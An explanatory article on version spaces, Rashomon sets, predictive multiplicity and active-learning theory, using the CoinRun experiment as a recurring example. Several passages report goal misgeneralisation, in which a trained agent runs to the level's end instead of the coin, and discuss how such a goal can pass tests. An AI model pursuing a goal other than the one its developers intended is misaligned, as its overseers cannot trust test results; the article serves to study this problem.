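# Rashomon sets, version spaces and the multiplicity of near-optimal models

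## What it means for many models to fit the same training

In machine learning, a program fits a model to data by searching a large set of candidate rules for one that matches the training examples. Often many rules match the examples equally well, or nearly so, but work differently inside or give different answers for new cases. Researchers have studied these competing rules under the names version spaces, Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity. The same problem arises in training an agent, a program that acts in an environment, because different goals can account for the same successful behaviour.

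For example, in the video game CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching the coin earns the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves and earn the same reward, so success in training is equally good evidence for both. The two goals call for different moves only when the coin is somewhere else. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this agent to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training.

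### Version spaces and Rashomon sets

A hypothesis class is the set of models a learner can choose from. The version space consists of the models in that class that agree with every training example. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented the idea and an algorithm that finds every version of a rule consistent with the examples.

In the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, Mitchell's 1997 textbook gives a small example in which a learner has to predict on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport. Each day is described by six attributes (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast). A hypothesis either requires one value of an attribute or allows any value, so "sunny sky and strong wind, whatever the rest" is one hypothesis. There are 973 distinct hypotheses, including the one that Aldo never enjoys the sport. After four labelled days,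 three that Aldo enjoyed and one that he did not, six hypotheses fit all the training data. The two broadest require only a sunny sky or only warm air, and the narrowest requires sun, warmth and strong wind together. For a sunny, warm day with light wind, three of the six predict that Aldo will enjoy the sport and three predict that he will not.

One wrong label eliminates the true rule from the version space, and with enough further examples the version space ends up empty. It can also end up empty when every label is right but the class is too narrow to express the true rule. Most real data have one of these problems, so a graded measure of fit is more useful than strict agreement. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits the training data, and the simplest is the error rate, the share of examples the model gets wrong.

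The Rashomon set is the set of all models in the class whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance, written ε, of the best achievable loss. If L(f) is the training loss of model f and L* is the lowest loss in the class, the condition for membership is

L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set in this form and allow ε to be zero. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people testify about the same incident, reporting the same facts but telling very different stories. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, borrowed the title to describe cases where many different equations in a class have about the same minimum error rate.

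In Breiman's simplest example, an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. One choice has the lowest error, but many others generally fall within a tolerance of 1% of it, and each gives a different account of which variables matter.

With the error rate as the loss, a version space is a Rashomon set with zero tolerance, provided that some model in the class fits the data perfectly. In that case L* is zero, and only models with no training errors satisfy L(f) ≤ 0. If no model fits perfectly, the two sets differ. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 25 points at each corner of a square, where two opposite corners are labelled positive and the other two negative. A linear classifier separates the classes with one straight line, so it must get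 at least one corner wrong, and the version space is empty. The zero-tolerance Rashomon set contains classifiers with four different patterns of prediction, each of which misclassifies a different corner and is right on 75 of the 100 points.

*On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) also describes an "anchored" Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss is at or below a fixed ceiling, regardless of the best model's loss. With a ceiling of zero, this set would be the version space, even when that space is empty.

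Predictive multiplicity is the existence of near-optimal models that give conflicting predictions for the same case. In the square, any two of the four patterns conflict on 50 of the 100 points, though all four are equally accurate. Marx and colleagues' formal definition requires a conflict on at least one *training* example. A version space never meets this definition, because all its members give the right answer on every training example and can conflict only on new cases, such as Aldo's day of light wind. A wider definition that counts conflict on any case suits agents better, since the coin agent's two candidate goals also conflict only outside training.

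The number of models in a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much they disagree, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the two as separate dimensions. One reason is that a set can contain many duplicates. Parikh (2026) points out in *Why are there many equally good models?* that swapping the neurons within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons therefore has more than 3.6 million arrangements that make identical predictions. But models with similar accuracy can also rely on different variables. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared models that predict whether people will default on a loan. Logistic regression reached 73.1% accuracy and a two-layer additive risk model reached 73.8%. Scrambling the variable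 that measures how much of their available credit people are using raised the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and had no effect on the additive model.

Researchers often report the size of a Rashomon set as the Rashomon ratio, which is the size of the set divided by the size of the hypothesis class. The ratio depends on how one measures size. Semenova and colleagues count models when the class is discrete and all models have equal prior weight; otherwise they weight models by a prior probability. Even a simple count depends on whether one counts distinct hypotheses or the ways to write them. Aldo's six hypotheses are about 0.6% of the 973 distinct ones. But the notation allows 5,120 ways to write a hypothesis, most of which mean "never", and the same six are about 0.1% of those.

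Probability theory leads to the version space by another route, which the same textbook follows in the chapter *Bayesian Learning*. Three assumptions are necessary: the labels contain no errors, the true rule lies in the class, and there is no reason in advance to favour any hypothesis. The last of these is a flat prior. It gives each hypothesis probability 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses in the class. A hypothesis that contradicts an example then drops to zero. If V hypotheses survive, the data had probability V/N overall, and Bayes' theorem gives each survivor

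(1/N) ÷ (V/N) = 1/V.

After the observations, a flat prior over the class becomes a uniform distribution over the version space. Each of the 973 hypotheses about Aldo starts with probability 1/973, and the six that remain end with probability 1/6. An uneven prior leaves the same six, as long as none of them started at zero, but their probabilities stay in the same proportions as in the prior. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) defines the noise-free version space as the hypotheses that still have positive probability after the observations.

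### Policies, rewards and goals

The model trained for an agent is a policy, which gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A policy is trained to achieve high reward rather than low loss, so the counterpart of a Rashomon set is the set of policies whose average reward, under the reward function used in training, is within ε of the best.

A trained agent's goal is the reward function that best describes what it pursues, which may differ from the training reward. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective" and the goal the "behavioral objective". The term "goal" describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network stores a statement of that goal.

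In the coin game, the training reward is 10 for touching the coin and 0 for everything else. *CoinRun* (2023) defines the rival goal as a reward of 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level. The two rewards differ, but the same behaviour maximises both on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues note that "go to the tall wall" could also explain the agent's behaviour, and they needed a further experiment to distinguish it from "go right".

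Multiplicity arises at two levels. Several policies can earn the full training reward and differ only in states that never came up in training, and several goals can describe what one policy does in the states that did come up. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in training and those met later, can expose both. If the agent stays competent after the shift but pursues something other than the training reward, the failure is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that when the training environment is ambiguous between the training reward and a substantially different goal, training may produce an agent that optimises the different goal in new situations. The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability.

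### Three causes of multiplicity

Parikh divides the causes of multiplicity into statistical, structural and procedural ones. In practice, they differ in what would remove the multiplicity.

Statistical multiplicity comes from small samples and noise, and it shrinks with more data. A model's loss on a sample differs from its loss on the whole population. Standard theory bounds the gap by a quantity proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the hypothesis class is. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. Models whose true losses differ by less than the bound are indistinguishable in practice. Rudin and colleagues also describe a less direct effect of noise. Noisy outcomes make the loss vary more from sample to sample, which makes overfitting easier. Analysts respond by switching to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of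 the members tends to be near-optimal.

Structural multiplicity persists however much data of the same kind one collects. Some loss functions have several equally low points at any sample size. In other problems, the data lack the information needed to choose between models. For example, suppose observations of three quantities fit a chain in which X affects Y and Y affects Z. A model in which Y affects both X and Z would fit them equally well. Changing X by hand would change Z only in the chain, but no amount of passive observation can distinguish the two models. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer only to a set of possibilities. Parikh treats it as a special case of the Rashomon effect in which the tolerance is zero and the multiplicity remains at any sample size.

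Procedural multiplicity comes from the training procedure and related choices, such as random starting weights, stopping early, or restricting the model class so tightly that it excludes the best model. Its boundary with structural multiplicity is not sharp. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The existence of these solutions is structural, but the procedure determined which one each run reached. Parikh concedes that in practice it is hard to attribute multiplicity to just one of the two sources.

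The coin case is structural by Parikh's criterion, which concerns predictive models but also applies to game-playing agents. "Get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves in every level with the coin at the right-hand end, so a million more such levels would not distinguish them. An agent trained on 100,000 such levels of *CoinRun* still did not seek out the coin. A perfect optimiser would not help either, since both goals lead to the maximum reward. Choosing between the goals requires either a different kind of data, namely levels with the coin somewhere else, or an assumption about which goal is more likely.

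The placement of the coin allows more than one hypothesis to fit the training data equally well. The training procedure still matters because it contributes to the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes the learner prefer one of these hypotheses over another. Langosco and colleagues conclude that when training leaves the reward underspecified in this way, goal misgeneralisation is unavoidable if the learner's biases do not match the intended behaviour.

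### Which models fit, how to find them, and which one training produces

These are three separate questions, and evidence on one of them can leave the others wide open.

The hypothesis class, the loss and the tolerance determine, in principle, which models fit, but finding those models requires computation. A program can check each of Aldo's 973 hypotheses and remove those that don't fit, but the textbook calls this approach unrealistic for all but the most trivial classes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the first algorithm to find every good model in a nontrivial class appeared only in 2022, for sparse decision trees. Parikh lists describing the Rashomon sets of deep neural networks efficiently as an open problem.

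Even a complete list of the models that fit would not be enough to predict which one a training run will produce. Under a flat prior, each of the six surviving hypotheses about Aldo has probability 1/6. But Find-S, an algorithm in the same textbook, always returns "sunny, warm and strong wind" on these four days, because it starts from the narrowest hypothesis and widens it only when an example requires it. The 1/6 expresses uncertainty about the true rule and would be a bad forecast of Find-S's output.

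Neural networks have no such simple rule, but their preferences are not random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The training reward did not constrain most of these choices, but the agents were fairly consistent, and the shape of the training target tended to guide them more than its colour. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could significantly change what the agent pursued.

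## Proofs about the set of hypotheses consistent with the data

Checking hypotheses one by one works for Aldo's 973, but not for the 2^100 possible rules when a rule may require any combination of 100 yes/no features. Mitchell's 1977 algorithm, which he developed further in a 1982 paper, describes the whole version space without listing its members. He discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Later proofs show how many examples are enough to shrink the version space and how much its members can still differ.

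### Boundary sets and candidate elimination

The algorithm relies on an ordering of hypotheses from specific to general. A hypothesis accepts a case if it classifies the case as positive, and rejects it otherwise. One hypothesis is more general than another if it accepts every case the other accepts and at least one more. In the example of Aldo's water sport, "sunny sky" is more general than "sunny sky and strong wind". Neither "sunny sky" nor "warm air" is more general than the other, because each accepts some days that the other rejects.

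The specific boundary of the version space, S, contains the most specific hypotheses that fit all the examples, and the general boundary, G, contains the most general ones. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* states a theorem that S and G determine the whole version space, which consists of every hypothesis in the class that lies between a member of S and a member of G, including the members of both sets.

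Suppose h is at least as general as some s in S, and some g in G is at least as general as h. Since s accepts every positive example, so does h. Since g rejects every negative example and h accepts nothing that g rejects, h also rejects every negative example. So h fits the data. Conversely, suppose the class is finite and h fits the data. Moving from h to a more specific hypothesis that also fits, and repeating until there is none, leads to a member of S. Moving to more general hypotheses in the same way leads to a member of G.

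The candidate elimination procedure updates S and G after each new example. At the start, S contains the most specific hypothesis in the class and G the most general.

- After a positive example, delete from G every hypothesis that rejects it. Replace each hypothesis in S that rejects it with the smallest generalisations that accept it, and keep only those that lie below some member of G.
- After a negative example, delete from S every hypothesis that accepts it. Replace each hypothesis in G that accepts it with the smallest specialisations that reject it, and keep only those that lie above some member of S.

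The algorithm also drops any member of S that is more general than another member, and any member of G that is more specific than another.

A small version of the coin problem shows the steps. Objects have three yes/no features: yellow, round and far right. Each goal is a conjunction of required features, and it rewards the agent for reaching any object that has all of them. There are eight such goals, including one that requires nothing and accepts every object. Suppose the true goal is "yellow and round".

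| Label added | S | G | Conjunctions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | yellow, round and right | no requirement | 8 |
| All three features: positive | yellow, round and right | no requirement | 8 |
| No features: negative | yellow, round and right | yellow; round; right | 7 |
| Yellow, round, not right: positive | yellow and round | yellow; round | 3 |
| Only yellow: negative | yellow and round | round | 2 |
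| Only round: negative | yellow and round | yellow and round | 1 |

The first positive example changes nothing, since all eight conjunctions accept an object with every feature. The negative example rules out the conjunction with no requirement. Its smallest specialisations, which add one requirement each, become the three members of G. These two examples resemble training in which the features always occur together, and they leave seven of the eight conjunctions as possible goals. The seven disagree about every object outside the training data. One accepts an object that is yellow but neither round nor far right, and three accept an object that is yellow and round but not far right.

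The third label is the most informative because it separates "far right" from the other two features, removing the four remaining goals that require an object to be far right. The last two labels rule out "yellow" and "round" as sufficient conditions. S and G are now identical, so the algorithm can detect that only one hypothesis is left.

Even before that point, the boundaries can settle the labels of some new cases. The whole version space accepts a case if every member of S accepts it, and rejects a case if every member of G rejects it, so the label is certain in both situations. After the third label, for instance, all three remaining goals reject an object that is only far right, although no such object has appeared. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses this property to learn action models, which describe when an agent can take an action and what the action changes.

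The same idea applies when the hypotheses are reward functions. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), each example is a pair of trajectories with a label for the preferred one, and each batch of labels cuts away part of the space of reward parameters. The paper's main proof shows that all surviving parameters are consistent with every earlier label and that the true parameters are never cut.

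### Why the boundaries can become too large

S and G are useful only while they stay small, and G often grows large. Suppose objects have 20 features in ten pairs, and the first example is positive and has all 20. Ten negative examples follow, each lacking both features of a different pair and having the other 18. To reject a negative example, a conjunction must require at least one feature of the pair that the example lacks. The most general conjunctions that fit the data therefore require exactly one feature from each pair, so G has 2^10 = 1,024 members after 11 examples. With 30 pairs and 31 examples, G would have more than a billion members, while S would still have one.

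Haussler proved in 1988 that G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, even for simple conjunctions. A program can avoid storing G by keeping S and a list of the negative examples. A hypothesis is then consistent with the data if it is at least as general as S and rejects every example on the list. According to Mitchell's textbook, Hirsh showed in 1992 that learning without G takes polynomial time in some cases.

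The size of the version space is easy to compute in the example with ten pairs. Each pair allows three choices (one feature, the other, or both), so 3^10 = 59,049 of the 1,048,576 conjunctions remain. Most problems do not split into independent choices like this. In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) computes exactly how many candidates remain for a hidden object, such as a secret key or a fault in a circuit, in problems where researchers had thought an exact count infeasible.

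### What happens when every rule is allowed

The three-feature example worked because the class contained only conjunctions. If the true rule had been "yellow or round", the version space would have ended up empty. The obvious remedy is to allow every possible rule. There are eight kinds of object, and a rule can accept or reject each, so there are 2^8 = 256 Boolean functions.

Each label for a new kind of object now halves the set. The first two labels reduce 256 functions to 64, and for each of the six unseen objects, exactly 32 of the 64 accept it. For any such object, each surviving function can be paired with the function that differs from it on that object alone. Both fit the training data, because they agree on everything in it. One accepts the object and the other rejects it, so half of the 64 accept it.

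More labels do not help to classify the objects that remain unlabelled. After all five labels in the table, eight functions survive, one for each way to label the three unseen objects. Four of the eight accept an object that is only far right and four reject it, whereas the surviving conjunctions all agreed on that object after three labels. Reducing the 256 functions to one would require a label for every object. In Aldo's case there are 96 possible days and 2^96 rules, about 8 × 10^28, of which the original class can express 973. Four labels would leave 2^92 of the unrestricted rules, and for each of the other 92 days, half of those rules would give one label and half the other.

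Mitchell made this argument in 1980 to show that learning needs a bias. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* states that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying any case it has not seen. It defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assumptions that, together with the training data, would let one deduce the learner's answers. If candidate elimination answers only when the whole version space agrees, its bias is just the assumption that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Find-S, which always picks the most specific consistent rule, also assumes that a case is negative unless its other knowledge implies otherwise.

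A bias need not exclude any hypothesis. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* distinguishes three kinds of bias. A language bias limits what the learner can express, for example to conjunctions. A preference bias ranks the hypotheses, for example by favouring smaller decision trees. A search bias comes from the order in which the algorithm explores the hypotheses. Decision trees can express any Boolean function, so a decision-tree learner can generalise only through its preference and search biases.

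If any assignment of rewards to situations counts as a goal, even a complete and correct list of the goals that fit the training data gives no information about the agent's behaviour in situations that training did not reach. Among the fitting goals that assign only rewards of zero or one, half will reward any such situation and half will not. A useful list needs either a restriction on what counts as a goal or a reason to give some goals more weight than others. Researchers dispute whether one can predict an agent's goal by counting the goals that fit.

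### How many random examples are enough

Restricting the class also makes it possible to prove a guarantee within the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The guarantee assumes that examples are drawn independently at random from a fixed distribution, that their labels are correct, and that the true rule is in the class H. A hypothesis's true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new case from the same distribution. Here ε is a limit on true error, not the tolerance of a Rashomon set.

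In 1988, Haussler published a bound on the probability that, after m examples, the version space still contains a hypothesis whose true error exceeds ε.

1. A bad hypothesis gives the right label for one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gives the right label for all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m.
2. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class. The chance that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
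3. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), the chance is at most

|H|e^(−εm).

To keep this below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*, which accompany Mitchell's textbook, apply the formula to Aldo's case. With 973 hypotheses, a 10% limit on error and 95% confidence, the formula gives 10 × (6.88 + 3.00) = 98.8, so 99 examples are enough. That is more than the 96 possible days, although random examples can repeat. The bound has to hold for the worst rule and the worst distribution, and Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* says that such bounds are likely to be too pessimistic in practice.

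The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, so some large classes still need few examples. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million conjunctions of required features, and 169 examples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. If every Boolean function of the 20 features is allowed, |H| is 2 to the power 1,048,576, and the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, even though only 1,048,576 kinds of object exist. The guarantee is still valid, but here it comes from having seen most of the objects that are likely to appear. The guarantee does not contradict the half-and-half result, because the functions remain evenly split on every object that has not appeared.

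The bound holds simultaneously for every hypothesis consistent with the data, so, as Haussler (1986) noted in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, it does not matter how the learner found its hypothesis. If the class is small enough and the sample large enough, any hypothesis that fits the sample will do well on new cases from the training distribution, whichever one training produces.

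This bound applies only to the training distribution. Suppose training shows only objects with all three features and objects with none. Seven of the eight conjunctions remain consistent with the data, however many examples follow, and all seven have a true error of exactly zero on that distribution. But if the agent later meets only objects that are yellow and round but not far right, three of the seven conjunctions accept every object and the other four reject every object. Measured against the goal "yellow and round", those four have an error of 100%.

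If a shift makes no case more than k times as likely as it was in training, a hypothesis with a true error of ε in training has an error of at most kε after the shift. With k = 3, an error of 1% can rise to at most 3%. No finite k exists if the shift introduces cases that never occurred in training. Moving the coin in CoinRun introduces such cases, so the bound doesn't limit how often an agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level will go wrong.

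### How one wrong label can mislead the learner

All these proofs assume correct labels. If any label is wrong, candidate elimination deletes the true rule. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that 99 labels are all correct is about 37%.

In the three-feature example, suppose the first four labels are correct but the last is wrong, and an object that is only round is labelled positive. After the first four labels, the remaining goals were "round" and "yellow and round". The false label eliminates "yellow and round", which is the true goal, and S and G both become "round". To the learner, this looks exactly like successful learning. If an object that is round and far right but not yellow is then correctly labelled negative, "round" is also eliminated and the version space is empty.

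An empty version space at least shows that something is wrong, but some errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose instead that the false label marks the yellow, round object that is not far right as negative. The conjunction of all three features then fits that label and the correct labels for all seven other kinds of object. The learner settles on the wrong goal without meeting a contradiction, unless the mislabelled kind of object comes up again with its correct label.

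One way to handle false labels is to keep every hypothesis that contradicts at most a fixed number of labels. In the first case, where the object that is only round has a false label, allowing one contradiction leaves two conjunctions after five labels: "round" and the true goal, "yellow and round". Both remain when all eight kinds of object have one label each. Each contradicts exactly one of the eight labels, and the data cannot show which of those two labels is false. Allowing for noise therefore keeps the true rule, but it also keeps a false one that strict consistency would have removed. If the loss is the error rate, these two conjunctions form a Rashomon set with zero tolerance, since both have the lowest loss, 1/8.

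The theory has a matching repair, called agnostic learning, which does not assume that any hypothesis in the class is perfect. The learner looks for the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. The bound then limits the gap between a hypothesis's error in training and its true error, and *Computational Learning Theory* gives the number of examples needed as

m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Aldo's 973 hypotheses now require 494 examples, five times as many as before, because the formula now contains the square of ε. With 494 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that no hypothesis in the class has a true error more than ten percentage points above its training error. The guarantee therefore covers every member of a Rashomon set, again only for cases from the training distribution.

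### The fewest examples that single out a hypothesis

A teacher who already knows a rule can choose examples that identify it more efficiently than random ones. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how few examples the teacher needs. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of labelled examples consistent with that hypothesis and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hypothesis that needs the most examples.

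For conjunctions of required features, they proved that the smallest teaching set has min(r + 1, n) examples, where n is the number of features and r is the number that the target requires. The teacher first shows a positive example that has only the required features, which proves that no other feature matters. Each of r negative examples then lacks only one required feature, which proves that this feature is necessary. For "yellow and round", these are the last three labels in the table, which would have identified the goal without the first two. With 20 features and two requirements, three well-chosen examples identify the goal exactly, whereas the earlier bound was 169 random examples for an approximately correct answer.

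The number of examples needed to teach a rule depends heavily on which other rules are in the class. If all 256 Boolean functions are allowed, each one needs all eight labels, because without the label for one object, two functions that differ only on that object remain. Even a small class can be as hard as possible to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe one that contains a rule accepting every case and, for each case, a rule that accepts everything except that case. Each example of the first rule eliminates only the rule that rejects that case, so teaching the first rule requires showing every case. Each of the other rules can be taught with one negative example, because no other rule in the class rejects the same case.

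The same problem arises when developers want to confirm that an agent has the intended goal. Suppose that, for each situation, the class of possible goals includes one that departs from the intended goal only in that situation. Then tests can establish the intended goal only if they cover every situation. Removing the rule without exceptions from Goldman and Kearns's class reduces its teaching dimension to one, so nearly all the difficulty comes from proving that there are no exceptions. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) cites an infinite class in which no rule has a finite teaching set, even though the class is very simple by a standard measure of flexibility.

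Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the smallest teaching set for a rule is equivalent to set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. The items are the rival hypotheses, and each possible example corresponds to the set of rivals it would eliminate. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always solves it in polynomial time. Repeatedly choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals gives a teaching set within a logarithmic factor of the minimum size. A learner that chooses its own questions without knowing the rule can never be sure of identifying it with fewer questions than there are examples in the rule's smallest teaching set.

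These results assume that the teacher cannot rely on the learner's preferences, so the examples must eliminate every rival hypothesis. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that modern learners instead pick a single hypothesis by minimising a loss plus a penalty for complexity. A teacher who knows how the learner chooses may need far fewer examples. For instance, Find-S learns "yellow and round" from one positive example, the yellow, round object that is not far right, even though three other conjunctions also fit the example.

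## Proofs and simulations of queries chosen by disagreement

A teacher who knows the true rule can choose examples that eliminate the other hypotheses. A learner does not know the rule, but it can find inputs on which the hypotheses that still fit its data make different predictions. It should request labels for those inputs because, if the true rule is among the hypotheses, labeling an input on which they all agree eliminates none of them. Much of active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples for people to label, is based on this idea.

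*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) turned the idea of choosing queries by disagreement into an algorithm. It fits several models, called a committee, to the same data and uses their disagreement to choose the next query.

1. Draw an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space.
2. Find an input that half of them accept and half reject.
3. Obtain the correct label for that input and add it to the training data.
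4. Draw a new committee from the smaller version space and repeat.

The version space is usually too complicated to measure directly, so the algorithm uses the committee as a sample of it. If half the members of a large committee accept an input, about half of the hypotheses in the version space probably do too. As the committee grows, the algorithm approaches exact bisection, in which every label halves the version space.

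### Why an even split yields one bit

The information in a label, measured in bits, is the number of times the label halves the version space. A label that leaves half of the space yields one bit, one that leaves a quarter yields two, and one that leaves a share p yields log₂(1/p).

Suppose a share p of the version space accepts an input. Under a flat prior, every surviving hypothesis is equally likely to be the true rule, so the label will be positive with probability p. A positive label leaves the share p and a negative label leaves 1 − p. The expected information is therefore

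H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

When half of the version space accepts an input, either label yields one bit. Any other split yields less on average. If one eighth accepts the input, a positive label yields three bits but comes up only one time in eight, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits.

In the three-feature example, seven conjunctions fit the first two labels. An object with exactly one feature splits them 1 to 6, which gives an expected 0.59 bits of information. An object with exactly two features splits them 3 to 4, which gives 0.99 bits, so it is the best first query. If the learner asks about the yellow, round object that is not far right and the label is positive, the remaining conjunctions are "yellow", "round" and "yellow and round". At most two more labels, for the object that is only yellow and the object that is only round, identify the correct one. If the label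 is negative, the four conjunctions that require "far right" remain. A yellow, far-right object that is not round splits these 2 to 2, and one more query separates either pair. Three queries are therefore always enough, but two are not, because two yes/no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities.

### Guessing a threshold

Seung and colleagues first analysed the "high-low" game, in which the learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1. Each query is a number, and the label shows whether the number is above or below the threshold. The version space is the interval between the highest number known to be below the threshold and the lowest number known to be above it.

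Suppose the learner sees ten random numbers with their labels. These numbers and the threshold, which is also random, divide the line from 0 to 1 into twelve gaps with an average length of 1/12. The version space consists of the two gaps on either side of the threshold, so its expected length is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the learner instead asks for the label of the version space's midpoint each time, ten queries reduce the length to 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

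A learner that picks a threshold at random from the interval will misclassify any new number that falls between its guess and the true threshold. Two random points in an interval are on average a third of its length apart. The expected error is therefore about 5.6% after ten random examples and 0.03% after ten bisecting queries.

Random examples become less useful because most fall outside the interval, where the label is already certain. After ten of them, the eleventh yields only 0.12 bits on average. In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues calculated that a committee of just two random thresholds yields 0.84 bits per query.

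They also found a game in which halving the version space with every query can leave a large error. The learner must locate two thresholds, and each new case concerns one or the other with equal probability. The version space is a rectangle, with one side for each threshold. If the learner asks only about the first threshold, each query halves the rectangle and yields a full bit of information. But after ten such queries the second threshold could still be anywhere, and the expected error is 17%. Splitting the ten queries equally between the thresholds also yields ten bits, but reduces the expected error to 1%.

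The number of bits therefore measures progress in identifying the rule, which can differ from progress in predicting new cases. A committee of two avoids this problem if it screens random cases from the real distribution instead of constructing them. Its members disagree more often about the threshold with the longer interval, so the learner asks about it more often.

### The perceptron simulation

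Seung and colleagues' second test used perceptrons. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. One perceptron with fixed weights supplied the labels, and others had to learn its rule.

In the simulation, the researchers trained two perceptrons on the same data with a standard algorithm, then moved each one at random within the version space to approximate a random draw from it. They generated random inputs until the two perceptrons disagreed about one, and added that input with its correct label to the data.

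The committee's queries were hardly better than random examples until there was more than about one example per weight. With random examples, the error eventually fell in inverse proportion to their number, so halving it required twice as many. The error fell exponentially with the committee's queries, so each halving required the same number of additional queries. Committees of different sizes performed almost identically, even with fairly large numbers of examples.

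The expected number of inputs the learner had to screen to find its next query grew in inverse proportion to its error. In the threshold game, two random members of an interval of length 0.001 disagree on only about one number in 3,000. The method saves labels, but it needs a large supply of unlabelled inputs and the computing time to screen them.

The theoretical curves for perceptrons came from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and the curve for the committee needed a further simplifying assumption. *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine* (Sollich, 1996) used statistical physics to derive an exponential fall in error for a multilayer network.

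### What Freund and colleagues proved

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, gave a rigorous proof for committees of two. Their algorithm takes random inputs one at a time. For each input, it draws two hypotheses from the version space and requests a label only if their predictions differ. It stops after a long enough run of inputs without disagreement.

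The theorem assumes that all labels are correct and that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. The true rule is drawn at random from a prior that the learner knows, and the learner can draw hypotheses from that prior restricted to the version space. The class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Every query has an expected gain of at least g bits, whatever the earlier queries were.

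Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops with an error below ε after fewer than

(10(d + 1)/g) ln(4m/δ)

labels. Here ε is again a limit on error, and m is the theorem's limit on the number of unlabelled inputs, which grows slightly faster than 1/ε. The constants are large, but the labels increase slowly. With d = 10, g = 0.672 and 95% confidence, the limit for an error of 1% is about 3,700 labels and 83 million unlabelled inputs. For an error of 0.1%, the limit on labels rises by only 11%, to about 4,100, while the limit on unlabelled inputs rises to more than a billion.

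In the proof, each query yields at least g bits on average, so the information from the queries grows at least in proportion to their number. But a class with VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways, so all m labels together contain at most d log₂(em/d) bits on average. The queried inputs are among these m, so their labels cannot contain more information than that. The gaps between queries must therefore grow exponentially, which means two random members of the version space disagree more and more rarely.

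Given the data, the true rule has the same distribution as a random committee member. Two members are therefore as likely to disagree about a new input as one member is to disagree with the true rule, so a long run of agreement between members is evidence that they are accurate. This argument depends on the prior.

The learner's prior does not have to be exact. If it gives every set of rules at least 1/λ of that set's real probability, the limit on unlabelled inputs rises by a factor of about λ², and the limit on labels rises only by an amount proportional to log λ. But the guarantee fails if the prior gives zero probability to a set of rules that might contain the true one, because then no finite λ exists.

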